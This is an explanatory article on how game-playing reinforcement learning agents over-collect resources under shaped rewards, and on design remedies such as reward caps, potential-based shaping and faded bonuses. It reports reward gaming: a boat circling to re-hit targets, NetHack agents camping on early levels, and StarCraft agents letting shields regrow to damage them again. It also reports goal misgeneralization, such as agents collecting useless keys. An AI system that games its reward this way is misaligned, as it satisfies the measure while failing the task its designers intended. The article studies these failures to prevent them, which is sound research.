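An agent that collects gold all game is playing well if gold is the score. It is hoarding only if collecting gold gets in the way of something that matters more, such as staying alive, making progress or winning. StarCraft II and μRTS games have a winner, so researchers can check whether extra gathering helped the agent win. Many exploration, survival and economy games have no such result, or have one that agents rarely reach. In those games, the designer has to decide what the resources are for before anyone can judge whether the agent has too many.

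In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players get points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappear after a while. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected agent behavior, describes an agent that researchers trained on the score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets over and over. It did not finish the race, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

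In the Minecraft task Treechop, the official goal is to gather wood. According to *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021), the agent gets a reward of 1 for each unit of wood, and the game ends when it has 64 units or runs out of steps. Chopping trees without a break is the right way to play Treechop, but an agent that did the same in the competition's main task, which is to find a diamond, would fail.

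### Gold and score in NetHack

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987. To win, the player must descend more than 50 levels, fetch the Amulet of Yendor and climb back to the surface. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, notes that this can take hundreds of thousands of steps. A reward given only for winning is therefore far too sparse for an agent to learn from.

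*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) introduced software for training agents on NetHack and set out seven tasks smaller than the full game, including collecting gold and raising the in-game score. An agent that stays on the first few levels during the gold task isn't neglecting anything, because going deeper isn't part of the task.

The score task is harder to judge because the paper recommends it as a temporary substitute for winning. The score depends on how deep the agent gets, how many enemies it kills, how much gold it collects and what it learns about potions, scrolls and wands. But the paper says raising the score is probably not enough to win, and expert players can win while keeping their score low.

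There is some evidence that agents neglect the rest of the game for the score. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents "camped" on early levels and repeatedly killed monsters instead of heading for the Amulet. They treat this as agents exploiting a flawed reward.

That account needs some caution, partly because the campers were collecting kills, not gold. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) describes the competition as a contest between symbolic programs and deep reinforcement learning, so some of the high scorers may have camped because they were programmed to. An agent may also stay on the early levels because it would die further down. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train the same agent on a different reward and see whether it went deeper.

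*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) used a language model to label messages from the game as helpful or unhelpful, and used those labels as a source of reward. Under one set of instructions, the model had to prefer agents that maximize their gold, and never prefer agents that kill monsters for points or go deeper into the dungeon. If an agent trained this way collects gold and stays near the surface, it is doing what its designers wanted.

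Gold doesn't always dominate an agent's learning, either. *SILG* (2021) gave an agent one of three NetHack tasks at random in each game: raising the score, collecting gold or exploring. With the tasks' ordinary rewards, the agent learned only to explore, because rewards for exploring came much more often. The researchers then had people play each task ten times, for up to 50 steps, and used their average result as the target. The agent got 1 for beating the target, with nothing extra for further gold, and −1 if the game ended first.

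Researchers still train NetHack agents on the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) rewards the change in score at each step, but also reports *BALROG*'s separate measure of progress, because an agent can raise its score without getting closer to winning. The progress measure can reveal this problem, but it doesn't affect what the agent learns.

### Paying for each Minecraft item once

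Getting a diamond in Minecraft takes many steps. The player chops logs, turns them into planks and sticks, builds a crafting table and makes a wooden pickaxe. The player uses it to mine cobblestone for a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. The player then smelts the ore in a furnace and makes an iron pickaxe, which can mine a diamond. In the MineRL competitions, agents had 15 minutes of game time to do all this.

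The 2019 MineRL competition rewarded an agent only the first time it completed each step towards obtaining a diamond. According to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the reward started at 1 and doubled with each step until the diamond, which was worth four times as much as the step before it. The diamond was therefore worth more than all the earlier steps together.

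An agent rewarded only the first time it completes a step has no reason to repeat that step for its own sake. Dharna and colleagues describe what happened without such a rule in StarCraft II battles, where agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including units whose shields grow back. The agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. An agent rewarded for every log could similarly keep collecting reward for as long as it can find trees.

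*SEIHAI* (2021) points out that repeated items earn nothing in the diamond task, even though the agent must collect enough of them to make its tools. After the first log, the agent has to learn the value of the next one from later rewards. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes a compromise that rewards the agent for each needed item until it has the required amount.

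### Twenty planks and no more

OpenAI used a more detailed version of this compromise. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained a network to imitate about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. They worked backwards from the pickaxe to estimate how many of each item a person would gather, and rewarded the agent up to that number. These are some of the rewards:

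| Item | Number that earns reward | Reward for each | Maximum total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | no limit | 8/3 | no limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | no limit | 8 | no limit |

The design divides the reward for each bulk item by the number needed, so a full set of planks is worth the same as one crafting table. If each plank earned 1, the same as a table, twenty planks would be worth twenty tables, and Baker and colleagues say this can make an agent concentrate on planks at the expense of the table.

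Dividing the rewards would not be enough to stop endless gathering. Chopping a log takes about three seconds, so an agent that did nothing else for ten minutes could collect at most 200 logs. At 1/8 each, they would earn 25 without a cap, while all the capped items together, including everything made of iron, earn 24. Walking between trees would reduce the number of logs, but chopping is also much easier than smelting iron, so an agent could still favor it. With the cap, logs never earn more than 1.

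A larger reward for diamonds would have been a poor substitute for the cap. The agent acted 20 times a second with a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward about 35 seconds away counted for half as much as an immediate one. People often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. With a delay of 10,000 actions, the diamond's reward of 8/3 is worth only about 0.0001, roughly a thousandth of the reward for collecting a log immediately. The cap works whatever the discount, because it removes the reward for the ninth log.

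Baker and colleagues did not cap the reward for diamonds and diamond pickaxes, to encourage the agent to keep going after its first success. Each pickaxe takes three diamonds, so collecting more diamonds still serves the goal as long as the agent turns them into pickaxes.

A capped reward can still be deceptive by favoring the wrong move, and Baker and colleagues give an example from their own reward. The fastest way to collect cobblestone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, leaving the crafting table behind. But the agent needs a table to make a stone pickaxe, so it would do better to pick the table up first.

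The best agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal managed these in 57%, 15% and 12% of games. The agent found diamonds slightly more often than people did, but rarely turned them into a pickaxe. The reward doesn't favor hoarding diamonds, because three diamonds earn 8 and making the pickaxe earns another 8. More likely, the agent often found fewer than three diamonds, ran out of time or never learned the last step properly.

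The results don't show how much the caps contributed, because all of the agents had the same caps. An agent that started from random behavior earned almost no reward. One that started from the imitation network earned about 13 per game, and another earned about 25 after extra training on videos of the early game. Without a penalty for moving away from the imitated behavior, the agent learned to obtain only the first four items.

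### Water and city tiles in Lux AI

In some games, an agent that doesn't gather can't survive long enough to learn anything else. *Centralized control for multi-agent RL in a complex Real-Time-Strategy game* (2023) studies a version of the two-player Lux AI contest in which each factory starts with 150 units of water, uses one every turn and is lost when it runs out. Robots can prevent this by digging ice and bringing it to the factory, which refines it into water. If neither player learns to do this, both lose all their factories after 150 turns.

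The researchers found this so hard to teach that their first reward covered only digging and refining ice. At this stage, more water is nearly always better. Later, a player has to use water to grow lichen without running out. With 100 turns left, a factory that grows nothing needs 100 units of water, and any more is useless unless the player uses it. The ice reward doesn't penalize using water, but it gives the agent no reason to grow lichen. The paper proposes training for a long period, then switching to a reward for the amount of lichen on the last turn.

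Another version of Lux AI makes the player with more city tiles the winner. *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) trained agents for it in three phases, because hand-made rewards can easily confine agents to a few patterns of play. A frequent reward first taught basic skills. Then the agents got a reward only at the end of the game, which depended on the difference in city tiles:

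$$\pm\sqrt{|N_{\text{self}}-N_{\text{opponent}}|}$$

In the last phase, they got 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The square root makes each extra tile worth less than the one before. A lead of 1 tile earns 1, a lead of 4 earns 2, and a lead of 25 earns 5. Still, the agent can gain by risking a win for a bigger margin. Suppose it can either win by 1 tile for certain or take an even chance of winning by 25 or losing by 1. The gamble is worth (5 − 1)/2 = 2 on average, twice as much as the certain win. In the last phase, the certain win is worth 1 and the gamble 0. The agent then has no reason to build more cities than it needs to win.

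### New cities that lower the score

Freeciv is a turn-based game modeled on *Civilization*. Each player founds cities, researches technologies, builds armies, and trades or fights with other players. *CivRealm* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists the highest score as one way to win, along with conquest and science. An agent that piles up points may therefore be playing to win.

Qi and colleagues trained an agent for more than 2 million steps on a score that combines population, technologies, units built and killed, and other statistics. The agent raised its score mainly by producing units. Qi and colleagues call this shortsighted, because founding more cities would make technology and the economy grow exponentially. But founding a city lowers the population at first, which lowers the score.

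By this account, the agent would have scored higher if it had founded more cities. It failed to optimise its reward, much like the StarCraft II agents that never bought extra workers. Qi and colleagues infer the shortsightedness from how the agent played, without comparing the agent with one trained on another reward. Their smaller practice tasks give the explanation some support, since agents did better when rewards were immediate than when the task required long-term planning.

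A high score can also be dangerous in Freeciv, because pirates invade once the score passes a threshold. Qi and colleagues saw this with two agents that used language models and were not trained on the score. The one with the better planning system grew faster and scored higher, but the pirates came earlier, and in some games the weaker agent survived longer. Every new citizen adds to the score, but for a player that mainly wants to survive, growing faster than it can build defenses is a mistake.

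### When the higher score belongs to the worse position

Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, measured how often the current score is misleading. They saved positions from 120-turn Freeciv games, had the built-in computer players finish each one eight times, and compared pairs of positions from different games. In 26% of the pairs with a clear difference in outcome, the position with the higher current score led to the lower final score, which they call a *scoreboard trap*.

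Traps made up 55% of pairs in the first tenth of the game, where the position with the lower score was more often the better one, and 8% in the last tenth. This may be partly because founding a city uses up citizens. Settlers use up two citizens under the default rules and one under an older set of rules, where 41% of the earliest pairs were traps. But the two sets of rules differ in other ways too, and in the third tenth of the game traps were more common under the older rules.

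Positions from different games also differ in their maps and their luck, so the researchers looked at games that agents in training had played from the same start. Among pairs with clearly different final scores, about a fifth were traps between turns 10 and 69, and 7 to 10% were traps after that. So even from the same start, rewarding the running score would quite often favor the worse line of play in the first half of the game.

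To get a better signal, Liu, Che and colleagues trained a language model to predict which of two positions would lead to the higher final score. The model was right on 77.5% of traps from games not in its training data. Five leading general-purpose models were right on only 26 to 34%, which suggests that they mostly relied on the current score. The researchers turned the trained model's comparisons into a potential function, which roughly estimates the final score that ordinary players would reach from each position.

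They trained agents on the last 20 turns of the game, then the last 40, the last 80 and finally all 120. The table shows how much the average final score rose in the last two phases, and where it ended up. Each result is the average of three training runs:

| Reward | Gain with 80 turns left | Gain in full games | Final score in full games |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Final score only | 5.04 | 2.87 | 23.21 |
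| Running score | 0.83 | 4.87 | 23.29 |
| Judge | 8.94 | 2.77 | 21.30 |
| Running score early, judge later | – | 5.21 | 22.37 |
| Final score early, judge later | – | 5.15 | 23.35 |

With 80 turns left, the agents learned a lot from the judge but very little from the running score. All three runs with the judge gained more than any run with the running score. The gains aren't perfectly comparable, because each agent began the phase with what it had learned from its own reward in earlier phases.

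In full games, the running score did about as well as any other reward. The three best rewards differed by only 0.14 points, far less than the typical difference between training runs. The judge alone did worst, probably because its ratings barely distinguished between positions before turn 30, when the current score was still a better guide. Agents trained on the running score also lost their whole civilization least often, in 3.5% of games, compared with 9.7% for agents trained on the judge alone.

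These agents were playing for the highest final score, and the running score is the same quantity measured earlier. Rewarding each turn's change in score can mislead an agent about individual moves, but it still favors the right result over a whole game. This would not hold for an agent that had to conquer its neighbors, because it could finish with an excellent score without conquering any of them.

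## How can a designer keep the benefit of a resource reward and avoid hoarding?

The approach with the best record in strategy games is to reward the agent for collecting resources only until it can run an economy, and then train it on the result of the game. The winners of the 2023 μRTS competition and the first Lux AI season both learned this way, although nobody has measured how much the switch itself contributed. Designers have several other options, including leaving out the resource reward. Whichever they choose, they should check what the agent has learned, because agents can collect too much of an item that never earned them a reward.

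### Leaving the bonus out, or rewarding something closer to winning

Removing the reward for gold prevents the agent from exploiting it. If there are enough recordings of competent play, imitation can replace the bonus, as it did for AlphaStar and for Goodfriend's later μRTS agent. Training first on small maps or against weak opponents can also work if the agent sometimes wins by luck, but this is less dependable, as Goodfriend found on the largest μRTS map. A short trial on the smallest map will show whether the agent ever wins without a bonus.

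A designer can reward what the resources buy instead of the resources themselves. The CodeCraft reward for a share of all the drones and the StarCraft II reward for a lead in supply both ignore unspent minerals, and both rise when the enemy loses units. The drawback is that an untrained agent must mine, build and train units before it receives any reward, so rewards closer to winning are less help to an agent that can't yet do the first step.

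### A better potential than a gold count

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but a potential based on unspent gold can put a beginner off buying an army.

Deducting the whole bonus at the end of the game avoids hoarding, but it can fail badly in long games. Forbes and colleagues tried it in Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus for exploring. Because later rewards are discounted, the final deduction must be larger than the original bonus to cancel it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and up to 4,500 steps, it can be about 10¹⁹ times as large. The agents soon learned to stand still and never scored a point.

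Another option is to learn the potential from a model's comparisons of pictures, as in Müller and Kudenko's 2026 system. Their software gives a vision-language model a short description of the goal and two images from the agent's training. The model describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, then picks one or states no preference. A second network learns a score $r$ for each image, so that the probability of preferring image 1 to image 2 is

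$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}.$$

The score, after rescaling, becomes the potential.

They tested the method on seven tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a window or a microwave, with five training runs per task. Agents trained with it learned faster than agents rewarded only for success, though only slightly on two of the tasks. The model's choices were surprisingly poor, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 75%. Always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. In four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders.

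Such errors can do less harm in a potential than in an ordinary reward. Adding a similarly learned score directly to the reward interfered with learning a good policy in three of the five tasks in the researchers' main comparison.

In another test, on opening a door, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with labels of known accuracy and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level. Learning clearly sped up once 60% of the labels were correct. But even agents with entirely wrong labels eventually did better than agents without shaping, after a slower start. They suggest that shaping may make exploration more efficient even when it points away from the goal. If so, some of the method's advantage doesn't depend on the accuracy of the model's labels.

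Nobody appears to have tried this image-based method in a game with resources. A general-purpose model might rate a position higher just because it is richer, much as the leading models in the Freeciv test seemed to rely on the current score. The potential would then steer a beginner towards hoarding.

### Limiting the bonus

The simplest way to limit hoarding is to cap the reward, as OpenAI did for logs and planks in Minecraft, or to give it only the first time the agent reaches a milestone. These limits work well when the designer knows how much is enough. In Minecraft a recipe fixes the amount, but in StarCraft II the right number of workers depends on what the opponent is doing. Subtracting the enemy's reward and shrinking rewards over time, as OpenAI did in Dota 2, don't require the designer to know the right amount, but the agent still has an incentive to keep gathering when it is ahead.

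Forbes and colleagues proposed a more selective limit in 2025, called action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS). It changes a bonus only when the bonus would make a worse action look better, or a better one look worse. The agent keeps separate forecasts of the task's reward and of the bonus. Let $V_T$ and $V_B$ be these forecasts for the current state, $Q_T$ the task forecast for an action, $b$ the bonus for that action, and $s'$ the next state. The gap between the state's total forecast and the action's is

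$$D=\big(V_T+V_B\big)-\big(Q_T+b+\gamma V_B(s')\big).$$

The algorithm then adds this correction to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number:

$$c=\begin{cases}\min(0,\;D-\varepsilon) & \text{if } Q_T<V_T\\[2pt] \max(0,\;D) & \text{if } Q_T\ge V_T\end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent is equally likely to attack or keep mining, and there is no discount. Attacking is better for winning but ends the income:

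| Action | Task forecast | Bonus forecast | Total | Correction | New total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep mining | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.1 − ε | 0.9 − ε |
| Attack | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average for the state | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | | |

The agent would prefer to mine before the correction, but afterwards attacking is ahead by ε. Each later update uses new forecasts. If mining had been the better action for winning, the agent would have kept the whole bonus. Potential-based shaping can't do this, because it makes the total bonus the same whatever the agent does.

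The proof assumes that forecasts are exact and that the training algorithm won't settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. Real forecasts are poor early in training. Before an agent has ever won, its task forecast should be about the same for every action, so the formula leaves a large mining bonus unchanged. This helps at first, because an untrained agent needs the bonus, but it also means the correction can't work until the agent can roughly predict which actions help it win.

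The researchers trained 20 agents on Montezuma's Revenge with each version of the method. Every version had a higher average score than the ordinary exploration bonus, but only one had a statistically significant lead (p = 0.038). That version introduced the correction gradually, starting from zero, so that the forecasts had time to improve. Because the researchers tested several versions, a p-value of this size is only modest evidence. The game has no economy, so it isn't known whether the method would prevent hoarding.

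### Fading the bonus out

A designer can reduce the weight of the resource reward during training until the agent is rewarded only for the game's result. If the agent has enough training left after that, it can unlearn the hoarding.

*Policy-invariant explicit shaping* fades the bonus out while keeping it separate from the task's value altogether. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, designed it for advice of any form, which could include a bonus for mining. The agent learns two values for each action. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from the task's own reward, and $A(s,a)$ is the expected total of future bonuses. When it exploits what it has learned, it picks the action with the highest

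$$Q(s,a)+\xi A(s,a).$$

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each game until it reaches 0, so a larger $C$ makes the bonus last longer.

Suppose mining has a task value of 0.4 and a bonus value of 0.3, while attacking has a task value of 0.5 and no bonus. The agent mines while ξ is above one third and attacks once ξ falls below that. It doesn't have to revise its estimate of either action's chance of winning, because the bonus was never part of that estimate.

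The first test of the method used a two-by-two grid. One set of advice rewarded moves towards the goal and another rewarded moves away from it. The agents found the shortest route with both, but slightly faster with the good advice. The gain was clearer on a 20×20 grid, where the advice favored moving right or down towards the far corner, and in Cart Pole, where it favored pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning.

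Choosing $C$ was easier in these tests than it would be in practice, because the researchers knew which advice was good. On the small grid, they used $C=50$ for the good advice but $C=5$ for the bad advice. The designer of a new game doesn't know in advance whether a mineral bonus is good advice.

### An earlier conversion that did not work

Behboudian and colleagues developed their method after finding a mistake in an earlier one. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues had proposed *dynamic potential-based advice*, which was supposed to turn any bonus into a potential-based reward. (Harutyunyan is also an author of the 2020 paper.) It learns a potential Φ for each state and action while the agent trains, using the bonus $b$ with its sign reversed. Once learning has settled, the potential satisfies, on average,

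$$\Phi(s,a)=-b+\gamma\Phi(s',a').$$

Rearranging the equation shows that the shaping reward, $\gamma\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a)$, equals $b$, so the conversion eventually gives back the original bonus. For example, a bonus for mineral income would still reward mineral income after the conversion.

Behboudian and colleagues show that shaping lowers each action's value by that action's current potential. Because the potential differs between actions, shaping can change how the agent ranks them. The original proof did not account for this because it assumed that the potential's starting value determined its effect on the agent's choices, so potentials that started at zero would need no correction. On the small grid with bad advice, agents using the 2015 method never settled on the shortest route, even when they began by exploring at random half the time.

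Adding the current potential back when the agent chooses an action restores the guarantee. But the corrected method learned more slowly with good advice than an agent with no advice. The potentials become more negative as the agent learns about the bonus, so adding the current one back discourages the actions that the advice favors.

### When the bonus fades too soon

Fading out a bonus can fail if the agent still depends on it. Forbes and colleagues adapted explicit shaping to Montezuma's Revenge by multiplying the exploration bonus by a weight that reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the weight approached zero, and never recovered. The researchers attribute the good start to the initial bonus being too large. Halving the initial bonus also made one version of their own method learn faster.

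Goodfriend's μRTS agent did not collapse like this when the weight moved from the shaped reward to the result reward. By then it was already winning most of its games, so the result reward could replace the shaped one. This suggests lowering the shaped reward's weight as the agent's win rate rises, instead of at a fixed point in training, and saving a copy of the agent to return to if its play deteriorates. There is little theory on how fast the weight should fall. In a 2026 review, Bahrpeyma calls the relationship between the speed of such changes and the stability of learning unresolved.

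A designer can also give the bonus only to a helper agent, as in Huang and Ontañón's action guidance. This is one of the few methods here that researchers have compared with an ordinary bonus in a game with harvesting. But it adds a second network and a schedule to tune, and the main agent can still learn the helper's behavior.

### What to record during training

The shaped return alone can't tell a designer whether an agent is learning to win or to hoard. In the 20-step game, with an income bonus of 0.01 per mineral, three policies would produce these records:

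| Policy | Shaped return | Wins | Game length | Minerals left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early attack | 1.5 | 100% | 8 | 0 |
| Late attack | 2.7 | 100% | 20 | 120 |
| Mining only | 2.0 | 0% | 20 | 200 |

If an agent switches from the early attack to only mining, its return rises by a third while its win rate falls to zero. If it switches to the late attack instead, its win rate stays the same, and the delay shows only in longer games and unspent minerals. A designer should therefore record return, win rate, game length and unspent minerals.

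If an agent's return keeps rising while its win rate stalls, it may be hoarding. It may also have reached the limit of what it can do against that opponent, or be improving its economy before it learns to use it. Recording the resource reward separately from the other rewards helps distinguish these cases. Hoarding is the more likely explanation if nearly all of the increase in return comes from gathering and games are getting longer.

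In self-play, an agent's win rate against its current version stays near 50% however well or badly both sides play, so the designer needs to measure win rate against a fixed set of opponents, including some that attack early. Müller and Kudenko similarly judged every method in their robot tasks on the original reward, without shaping.

### Testing what the agent plays for

A designer may not be able to tell from ordinary games whether an agent gathers resources to win or for the sake of gathering, because both kinds of agent mine at the start. The designer can set up positions in which the two kinds would act differently.

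To test for hoarding, a designer can give the agent a large stock and an army next to the enemy's last building, then see whether it attacks or goes on mining. The designer can then repeat the test with an empty stock. An agent that attacks in neither case may not know how, so the designer should first check that it can destroy a building in other positions. If it can, but leaves this one standing while its income continues, it is probably putting income ahead of winning.

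In a second test, the designer makes gold useless late in the game, for instance by closing the shop for the last five minutes. The agent has to be able to observe the change, and its workers need something more useful to do than mine, such as defending a base under attack. Otherwise, continued mining is only weak evidence that the agent values gold for its own sake. Even when both conditions hold, an agent that has never encountered a closed shop may keep mining out of habit, so the designer might include a few such games in training and test again.

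The third test is to remove the bonus and continue training from a saved agent. If the agent then keeps a smaller stock of resources, finishes games sooner and wins more often, the bonus was probably hurting its play. The designer should also continue training a copy with the bonus, since extra training alone could explain the improvement. If nothing changes, the bonus may have been harmless, or the agent may have learned a habit that rewards for winning can't change. Training several new agents without the bonus can distinguish between these explanations, but takes much more computation.

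A designer could also edit the gold count in saved positions and see how much the network's forecast of reward changes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using an agent for CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. They compared 950 images with and without a coin and found that the coin made no discernible difference to the forecast, which was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere.

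But the forecast doesn't always match what the agent does. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the CoinRun agent walked through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, although its forecast was highest just before the wall. The network had learned different things for forecasting reward and for choosing actions. Changes in the forecast can suggest which positions to test, but the designer still has to watch the agent play from them.

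### Over-collecting without a bonus

Langosco and colleagues also found that an agent can collect too much of something that has never earned it a reward. In their game Keys and Chests, a mouse collects keys in a maze and uses one key for each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful and collecting them all was the right way to play. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different mazes. The researchers then reversed the numbers, so that half the keys were useless. The agents still routinely went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, which only delayed their reward. Occasionally they spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that show the keys already collected.

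The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent still moves capably through new mazes, but acts as if it had a different goal from the one it trained on. They suggest that it learned to collect keys because keys come up more often than opened chests and were correlated with reward throughout training. They inferred this goal from the agent's behavior, and acknowledge that other goals might explain the same behavior in some of their games.

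A designer can distinguish this behavior from hoarding under a badly chosen bonus by checking the agent's return under its training reward. An agent that hoards because gold earns too much reward has a high return, while the key collector has a low one because the time it spends on useless keys earns nothing. If an agent's return drops when the designer puts it in a position with plenty of gold, changing the size of the gold bonus may not be enough to fix the problem.

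Goal misgeneralization also appeared with protective items. In a small grid game described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents collect apples and can pick up shields against monsters. When tested on 200-step games, agents trained on 25-step games collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on the longer games. In a short game, an agent that always prefers shields can do about as well as one that seeks them only while monsters are around, so training does little to favor the second behavior.

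### How many different games does it take?

More varied training can help. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Keys and Chests required a larger share of varied levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in levels that reveal over-collection. When training levels were drawn at random, agents kept over-collecting until about 10% of the levels were of the second kind. In another of their maze games, about 1% was enough.

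They also tested a way to find the revealing levels automatically. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that wastes time on useless keys has high regret on levels with few chests, so software that favors high-regret levels should make it practise those levels more often. The researchers prove that an agent which keeps its worst regret close to the minimum can't misgeneralize badly on any of the levels the software can choose from.

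The results depended on how well the software could estimate regret. The strongest method kept a collection of high-regret levels and created new ones by making small changes to them. When an algorithm calculated the best possible return exactly, agents trained this way played well even if only 0.001% of the original levels were revealing. When the software instead used the highest return the agent had achieved on a level, the same method did worse in Keys and Chests than drawing levels at random. With only three chests in the maze, an agent rarely gets a high return by chance, so the software underestimates how much better the agent could do.

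A designer would have the same difficulty in StarCraft II. It is more practical to add revealing games by hand, such as ones that start with a large stockpile of resources and a weak enemy nearby. Extra gathering must put the agent at a disadvantage in those games, for example by giving the enemy time to recover, or the agent still won't have a reason to stop.
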